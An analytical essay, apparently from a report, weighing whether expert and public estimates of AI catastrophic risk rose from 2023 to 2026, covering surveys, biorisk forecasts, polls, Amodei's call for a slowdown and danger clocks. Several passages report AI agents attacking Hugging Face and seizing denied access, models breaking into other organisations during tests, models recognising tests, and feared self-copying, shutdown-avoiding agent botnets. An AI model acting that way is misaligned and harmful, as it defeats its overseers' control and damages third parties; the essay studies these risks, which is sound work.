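Almost all of the rise from 0.38% to 25% comes from the changes in the second, third and fourth columns. The last group, leaders in AI safety, took the survey before a summit on existential security. People who think AI poses little danger rarely become leaders in that field, so the group's median was likely to be high, and it would surely have been high in 2023 too.

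Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question was slightly different, so the higher mean is weak evidence that the risk had tripled.

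The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a better design because it questions a standing group of experts repeatedly, so a change in the answers can't come from recruiting more worried people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In spring 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused disaster killing at least 10% of the world's population, the same proportion as in the 2022 tournament. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a September Bloomberg article, describes the institute's forecasts as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone. It concludes that AI "probably" will not, but that the odds are still worrying. The panel began too late to supply a figure for 2023, but it could show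 how these experts' views change from now on.

### The risk of an AI-assisted epidemic

The closest thing to a measured change in expert estimates of catastrophic risk concerns biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology lab work.

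Most of the experts didn't expect AI to reach this standard until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio compared models with teams of virologists, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, matched the best team. The experts had associated this ability with a fivefold rise in risk, and it existed within a few months of their forecasts.

The institute also asked about safeguards. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if synthetic DNA companies had to screen orders and customers, and AI developers kept such models closed and protected them against jailbreaks. The last column below assumes the yearly chance stays constant.

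| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

This design has a big advantage over a survey about p(doom). The experts named a consequence of a particular event before they knew it had happened, so the mood after the news couldn't affect their answers. Anyone who held both views consistently must have given the event at most a 20% chance, or their overall estimate would have exceeded 0.3%.

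This doesn't show that the real risk rose fivefold. The experts thought such a model would probably arrive in the 2030s, and they may have imagined that AI would have improved at much else by then. Instead, it arrived in 2025 as a model that could pass a written test. Novices got no large benefit in Active Site's laboratory trial that summer, which should lower the estimate from 1.5%, at least for attackers without training.

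A fivefold rise is also hard to reconcile with the institute's later forecasts, in which even fivefold uplift in a repeat of that trial only doubled the estimated risk. It would be odd for a good test score to raise the estimate more than success in a laboratory does. The two estimates might be compatible if the later forecasters had already included most of the danger in their starting figure, but the difference may also mean that such judgements are unstable.

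Part of the safeguard package is already in place, since the leading companies filter dangerous biology requests. But users of open-weight models can avoid those filters, so the figure of 0.4% is too optimistic for 2026. The expert estimate should now probably lie between 0.3% and 1.5%. This suggests that one kind of catastrophic risk has risen, though by an uncertain amount, and the study gives good reason to think that policy could reverse most of the rise.

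### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Like the virology experts, other forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts from 2022 that had come due. Four of them concerned AI's results on difficult tests. On average, the superforecasters had given what happened a 9.7% chance, and the experts had given it 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the Mathematical Olympiad result that had lowered Robins's trust in superforecasters. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

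Published AI researchers have also kept revising their forecasts. In 2023, they expected 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones sooner than respondents had a year earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059, while those surveyed in 2019 put the date at 2034. A 25-year change in three years suggests that neither group knew much about the date.

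The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a reason to trust them less on when AI advances will happen, but it doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger. Across all the questions that had come due, they were about as accurate as the experts, and people who were more worried about extinction were no better at forecasting than people who were less worried. Forecasting how AI will do in a mathematics contest requires a good sense of how fast AI improves, but forecasting extinction also requires knowing what very capable AI would do and how people would respond.

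Getting the date wrong also can't explain most of the gap in p(doom) between superforecasters and experts. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% combines a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2100 with a 0.76% chance that it then causes extinction. If they became certain it would arrive, their estimate would only double to 0.76%, still far below the experts' 3%.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Amodei's prediction about AI-written code largely came true at his own company but was too high for most other businesses. Forecasters who underestimate how well AI will do on tests may still overestimate how quickly it will change the wider world.

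### Expected arrival dates

Forecasters now expect very capable AI sooner than they did in 2022. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the estimated date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from about 2060 to 2042 in little more than two years. The earlier date implies a higher near-term risk even if p(doom) stays the same.

These dates depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of all occupations, respondents gave it an even chance by 2116 in the 2023 survey and by 2098 in the 2024 survey. The 2024 date is 56 years later than the one for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, although the two questions sound almost the same. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may picture a computer performing a task when asked about tasks, and a dentist losing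 their job when asked about occupations. Both dates moved earlier between surveys, so the shift toward earlier dates is much more trustworthy than either date.

By late 2026, some well-informed people expected far earlier dates than these. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

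Two weeks later, Patel released *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Ege Erdil argued for later dates. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (a very rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil counts as a sceptic in that debate, but his date is 58 years earlier than the one that published researchers gave in December 2024 for the automation of all occupations. Even allowing for different definitions, a forecast considered cautious in late 2026 would have seemed bold two years earlier. A 20% chance of such an explosion by 2029 is also cause for concern. If the explosion carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would add 2 percentage points to the risk over about three years.

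People disagree about whether AGI already exists. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought it still required a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to generalize much to the profession, but this disagreement makes it hard to compare predicted dates for AGI from different years. Some people may change their date because of progress and others because they have changed what they mean by the term.

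### What the disagreement turns on

Experts who have read the same papers give estimates of AI risk that differ a hundredfold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes the differences to disagreement about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond. Patel and Erdil disagree mainly about how AI will develop, which determines how long people have to notice problems and fix them.

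Views on alignment depend partly on what people think AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people might be unable to control. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance might make people complacent, or people who already find the danger implausible might not read about it.

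Forecasters often don't state their assumptions about how society will respond to AI, so these are easy to overlook. A forecaster who gives a low estimate may think that AI isn't dangerous, or that it is dangerous but governments will act in time. Another commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that it would therefore be a mistake to use low estimates as an argument against regulation, since the forecasters may be assuming that regulation will happen. The Delphi study reduces this ambiguity by asking about two levels of precaution separately.

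Disagreement is deepest about unprecedented events. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Humanity has survived every new technology so far, so they want strong evidence before predicting that the next one will be fatal. People who worry more reply that this record is nearly irrelevant because no earlier technology could plan, copy itself or outthink its inventors.

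In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one can reliably estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a theory of how asteroids move. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on intuition. A good record on elections or wars doesn't say much about a forecaster's accuracy on very unlikely events, because someone who puts the chance at 1% when it is really 0.01% can go uncorrected for a very long time.

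Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some familiar unlikely events. AI Impacts thinks its own survey respondents might show a weaker version of this effect.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better arguments or evidence could reduce disagreement among 22 people at opposite ends of the debate. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after long discussions. The participants then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would find that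 AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by only about 1 point.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would lead to very bad outcomes such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics also saw AI as a risk, but they mostly expected the world to change more slowly, which gives people more chances to correct mistakes. Because they expect slower change, three years of news is unlikely to produce agreement on whether total risk has risen.

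### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025, makes the fullest case for slow change. They consider AI important but "normal" in the same way as electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They reject the idea of AI as a new species whose intelligence will soon put it beyond human control.

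They separate three processes that people often treat as one. Researchers invent better methods and models, companies turn these into useful products, and organisations and individuals learn to use them. Each takes time, and the last is usually the slowest. For example, factory owners at first gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their buildings and work around the motors. Hospitals and banks have even more reason to be slow, because errors there can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. AI test scores can therefore rise rapidly without causing rapid change in the world.

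They also think tests exaggerate how useful models are. A model that passes the bar exam can do the part of a lawyer's work that is easiest to test, but not necessarily the rest, which is most of the work. Some knowledge also comes only from trying things in the world, which takes time. For example, a drug company can't use more computing power to find out sooner how patients react to a medicine over five years.

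Narayanan and Kapoor next argue that people's power to change their surroundings comes mainly from their tools and institutions, not their biological intelligence, and that people can use AI as another tool. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with such tools at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In their view, extra intelligence brings little advantage in these tasks because much of the outcome is unpredictable or depends on the other person.

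People could still hand power to an AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses have good reasons not to do this recklessly. A system would have to perform well on minor decisions before anyone trusted it with major ones, and one that tended to pursue its goals by destructive means would fail early. They also argue that people can control AI without perfectly aligning it. People can limit its access, monitor it, require approval for risky steps and shut it down, much as they do with dangerous machinery and human employees. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this supervision.

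"AI as Normal Technology" argues that it makes little sense to rely on models to refuse requests that could lead to misuse. A model asked to write a marketing email usually can't tell whether the user is a fraudster. Defences work better at later stages, through email filters, software updates and the screening of DNA orders. The paper therefore favours resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. It opposes trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power, create single points of failure and probably not last. Resilience is also useful whether or not one accepts the paper's forecast.

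If they are right, danger could have risen much less than models' time horizon, which has grown 240-fold since 2023. Several findings from 2026 fit this view. Naam's records show models doing far worse on companies' real work than on tests. The covert chatbot barely shifted its users' opinions in eight weeks. Britain's cyber agency found that the autumn's attackers were using old weaknesses, a threat that better maintenance can reduce.

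But slow adoption protects society only if dangerous uses also have to wait for slow institutions. Criminals can use AI for break-ins without a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory. AI companies have also adopted their own products very quickly, so AI research may speed up while the rest of the economy lags. Anthropic's models seem to have been improving about twice as fast by October 2026, and METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI.

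The attack on Hugging Face is the most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control. OpenAI had applied several of the measures they recommend, including restricted access and monitoring. Nobody had put the agents in a position of trust, yet they took access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was poor security of a familiar sort, and that OpenAI knows how to do better. The strength of that reply depends on whether companies generally have time to make such improvements before building more capable agents, which is the subject of the disagreement about speed. In July, OpenAI resumed testing within days of finding agents in control of its software store.

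## Public opinion, insiders' warnings and danger clocks

Researchers surveying experts often ask for a probability, but pollsters mostly ask the public how they feel about AI. Their polls measure *perceived danger*, meaning how dangerous people believe AI is. In the United States, worry about AI jumped in the first half of 2023, when the best models could do little on their own. The two repeated polls with the best samples found no more worry in 2026 than in 2023, although AI had become far more capable.

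### Questions repeated since 2023

Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in August 2023. That share has hardly moved since, according to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

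Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a question on whether AI does more harm than good. The share answering "more harm" fell and then rose again. Many of those who stopped choosing that answer seem to have moved to the middle one, equal harm and good, which grew from 50% to 57% in two years (Gallup, 2025).

Neither question is about catastrophe. The polling company YouGov has the longest series on that subject. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives results by political leaning for September 2026.

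| Share of Americans who | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46%, then 43% | 37%, then 43% | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending the human race. Concern has since risen by 19 points among liberals and stayed about the same among conservatives. If a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else changed their mind, the national figure would rise by about five points. Worry about extinction has therefore probably risen somewhat since 2023, but much less than one might guess from the news.

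YouGov's figures need more caution than the other two series because its respondents signed up for its panel themselves. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a review of American polls, leaves out all opt-in panels for this reason. It cites one such poll, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. An opt-in panel can still show a trend if its bias stays the same, but small changes in its results mean little.

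The national averages also hide large shifts in opposite directions by party. Pew Research Center found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were mostly concerned rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. An engineered epidemic would be equally dangerous to both, so at least one party's shift must have a cause other than the danger itself, and party politics is the obvious candidate. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found an even wider gap in September 2026, when 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

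Young people have also become more worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are mostly concerned about AI in daily life, up from 42% in 2023. But 73% of this age group also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier, and the question about daily life doesn't distinguish fear of unemployment from fear of extinction.

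### How to find a trend that isn't there

Comparing different polls can easily make the change in concern look much more dramatic. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", compared with YouGov's 46% from 2023. But a person can easily be concerned that future AI *could potentially threaten* survival without being concerned that AI *will* end the human race, which was YouGov's wording. The two pollsters also found their respondents in different ways.

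Selective comparisons between polls can also make concern about AI appear to have fallen. In April 2023, YouGov found that between 57% and 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the poll and the wording. In September 2026, 48% wanted to pause advanced AI, according to Kommersant's Russian summary of a poll for Politico. These figures don't establish that support for a pause has collapsed, and 63% in the 2026 poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

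### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, he also wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by 2030. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people.

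Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people at the company believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that both men said current models could not cause human extinction. They feared systems that might exist within a few years.

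Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown, which he had considered untenable in January. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thinks agents that were equally misaligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

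Amodei's plan has three parts. AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm that it is safe, but he does not want to halt training.

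Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 show the behaviour that worries people, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

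A slowdown is worth more when the danger is greater, but also when researchers can make better use of the time. Amodei could therefore have gone from opposing a slowdown to supporting one even if he thought the risk had not changed. He clearly does think it has grown, but it is unclear by how much, because he gives no probability in either essay. Extra time also has uses besides research on models. Legislators could have used a delay in 2023 as well, and Amodei says that society needs time to deliberate.

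The heads of rival companies reacted warmly. According to Outlook India, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". The newsletter writer Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, but Outlook India wrote that DeepMind was not endorsing a slowdown. Both may be true, since Hassabis could back the idea while his company carried on as before. Outlook India is also not very reliable on this subject, because it described the attack on Hugging Face as a joint project between the two companies.

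President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. These objections are about which country would gain from a slowdown. Neither they nor Musk's three words of approval are evidence about the size of the danger.

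### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

People inside AI companies are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, internal test results and incidents months before anyone else. But the facts they report are stronger evidence than their fears, because other people can check the facts. Coxon's posts contained few new facts. The attack he pointed to and the tendency of models to recognise tests were already publicly known. He mainly added his report that senior people were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press.

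The length of Coxon's experience at Anthropic was also exaggerated. He had been there for four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but Fortune's headline referred to what he had seen in three years at the lab. The three years included his time at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew.

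Coxon had no obvious financial motive. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so he gave up his shares by leaving. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

Amodei's interests are more complicated, as Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for selling shares to the public. One popular reading of his essay was that it was marketing for the sale, since calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed the essay around the sale, and Alberto thinks he is mostly honest because he was calling for safety rules long before he had any power to impose them.

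Amodei's interests could bias him in a more plausible way than the marketing theory suggests, because a slowdown that binds every company would help preserve the lead of those ahead, including Anthropic. He writes that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic would give up much less under such an agreement than by slowing down alone, so asking for one is weaker evidence of how worried he is. Kommersant reports that Altman gave safety as the reason OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026. If that was the reason, the decision would be stronger evidence of concern than a call for an agreement, but companies put off share sales for many other reasons.

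Insiders are also an unusual group. Anthropic attracts people who already believed that AI could be catastrophic, so its staff would probably have given alarming estimates in 2023 too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says the researchers shook the world by publicly acknowledging that AI might kill off humanity. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all signed a statement in May 2023 about the risk of extinction. The same article lists Amodei's own estimate of 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, so Hubinger's figure is unsurprising, although it covers only ten years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

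### Two danger clocks

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs an AI Safety Clock on which midnight is the point at which uncontrolled AGI becomes dangerous to humanity. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024, and in March 2026 IMD (2026) moved it from 20 minutes to 18. IMD's staff decide where to set it after considering regulation and news about AI's sophistication, autonomy and ability to act in the physical world.

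IMD's reasons in March included new models, the spread of agents and the Pentagon's plans for military AI. They also included computer chip exports, humanoid robot sales and layoffs at the payments company Block, which have much less to do with losing control of AI. IMD didn't say how much each reason counted, so a reader can't work out why they added up to two minutes rather than one or five. Another team with the same news could have chosen differently.

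IMD has also not tied a minute on the clock to any amount of time or probability, so extrapolating the hand's movement does not give a forecast. The hand moved 11 minutes in the first 18 months, and at that rate it would reach midnight around August 2028.

The better-known Doomsday Clock dates from 1947 and belongs to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. A board of experts sets it, usually each January, after discussing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies such as AI. It was set at 90 seconds to midnight in 2023 and at 85 seconds in 2026, the closest it has ever been. Because the setting reflects all these dangers together, it's impossible to tell how much of the five-second change is due to AI.

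The clock's history shows how much its setting depends on judgement. The artist who designed it, Martyl Langsdorf, first put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good there. The clock was at seven minutes again when the Cuban missile crisis, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war, began in 1962, and it stayed there because the crisis ended before anyone could reset it. The next change, in 1963, moved the hand away from midnight, to 12 minutes.

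A danger clock's setting depends on who sets it, and nobody can check it against a known standard, as a thermometer can be checked against boiling water. Both clocks are useful records of whether a group of informed people became more worried, and their published reasons are worth reading. But IMD's response to the new models and the Pentagon's plans is not further evidence of danger for a reader who already knows about them.

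### Why some dangers feel larger than others

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge risks. In one well-known study, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how often people die of various causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, but diseases killed more than ten times as many. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes and murder, which newspapers report, and underestimated deaths from diabetes and asthma, which newspapers mostly don't. People seem to judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so one vivid event can influence them more than a good statistic.

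Slovic later found that dread and unfamiliarity explain much of how risky a danger seems to people. Dread is high when a danger is uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high when a danger is new, invisible and poorly understood. In a study of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power riskiest, while a group of experts ranked it 20th.

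Advanced AI scores high on both qualities, so people would probably find it frightening whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 10%. This may partly explain why worry in Pew Research Center's polls jumped when people first heard about chatbots, then stayed flat for three years. The *kind* of danger became clear in 2023 and hasn't changed, and people may be much less sensitive to its size.

The wording of a poll can produce a similar effect. In April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named possible causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be worried about its end in general, but naming a cause gives people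 something to picture.

The media can amplify all this. In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues described how journalists, campaigners and officials pass on news of an event and add their own interpretation, until its effects far exceed the direct harm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly but badly damaged the American nuclear industry. News of Coxon's resignation has reached far more people than any technical report on AI, though the resignation harmed no one.

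News about the calls for a slowdown changed surprisingly few minds, however. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of Americans said they had followed it. Yet the share who thought AI was bad for society was 39% on 20 September, compared with 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so chance alone could explain the difference.

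None of this research shows that people overestimate the danger of AI. It is reasonable to care more about a risk that could kill millions at once than about asthma, even if asthma has killed more people so far. Judging by examples can also make people too calm about a catastrophe that has never happened, because they have no example to remember. Before 2020, few people in Europe or America could picture a pandemic closing their children's school.

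### How to judge a rise in alarm

When people become more alarmed about AI, a reader can start by looking for the evidence that changed their minds. Amodei's essay has stronger outside support than Coxon's posts. Outside investigators had already examined the attack on Hugging Face when he wrote it, and METR's November study later supported his claim about acceleration, although METR dates the start of the acceleration to around October 2025 rather than the summer of 2026.

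New evidence should change a person's mind only to the extent that they didn't expect it. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) cites the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation alone, so signs of this in September should have changed his mind only a little. The attack on Hugging Face was probably more surprising, at least in scale.

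Several warnings also count for more if they come from separate sources. If you put the chance of serious danger at 10%, and think an insider is twice as likely to sound the alarm when the danger is real as when it isn't, one warning should raise your estimate to about 18%. Three independent warnings should raise it to about 47%, because each doubles the odds. But if all three rely on the same evidence, the second and third add nothing, and your estimate should stay at 18%. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all worked at the same company, and Coxon said that some of his most alarming phrases were quotations from colleagues there. Together, their warnings count for more than one independent warning but much less than three. The incidents are more independent. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into other organisations during tests, and Meta reported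 a similar case in August.

It is hardest to find out whether the opposite evidence would have made people less alarmed. By the rule of conserved expected evidence, if a summer with several break-ins is a reason to worry more, a summer without any would have been a reason to worry at least slightly less. An alarming event can also be partly reassuring. Robins took the past year's incidents partly as a sign that people would notice a dangerous AI and stop it. It therefore helps to ask alarmed people in advance what would reassure them, and to ask calm people what would worry them. Amodei's fear about the botnet is specific enough to check in this way. If tests in September 2027 show that the best agents are still far from able to build one, he should become less worried, and so should anyone who became more worried because of him.
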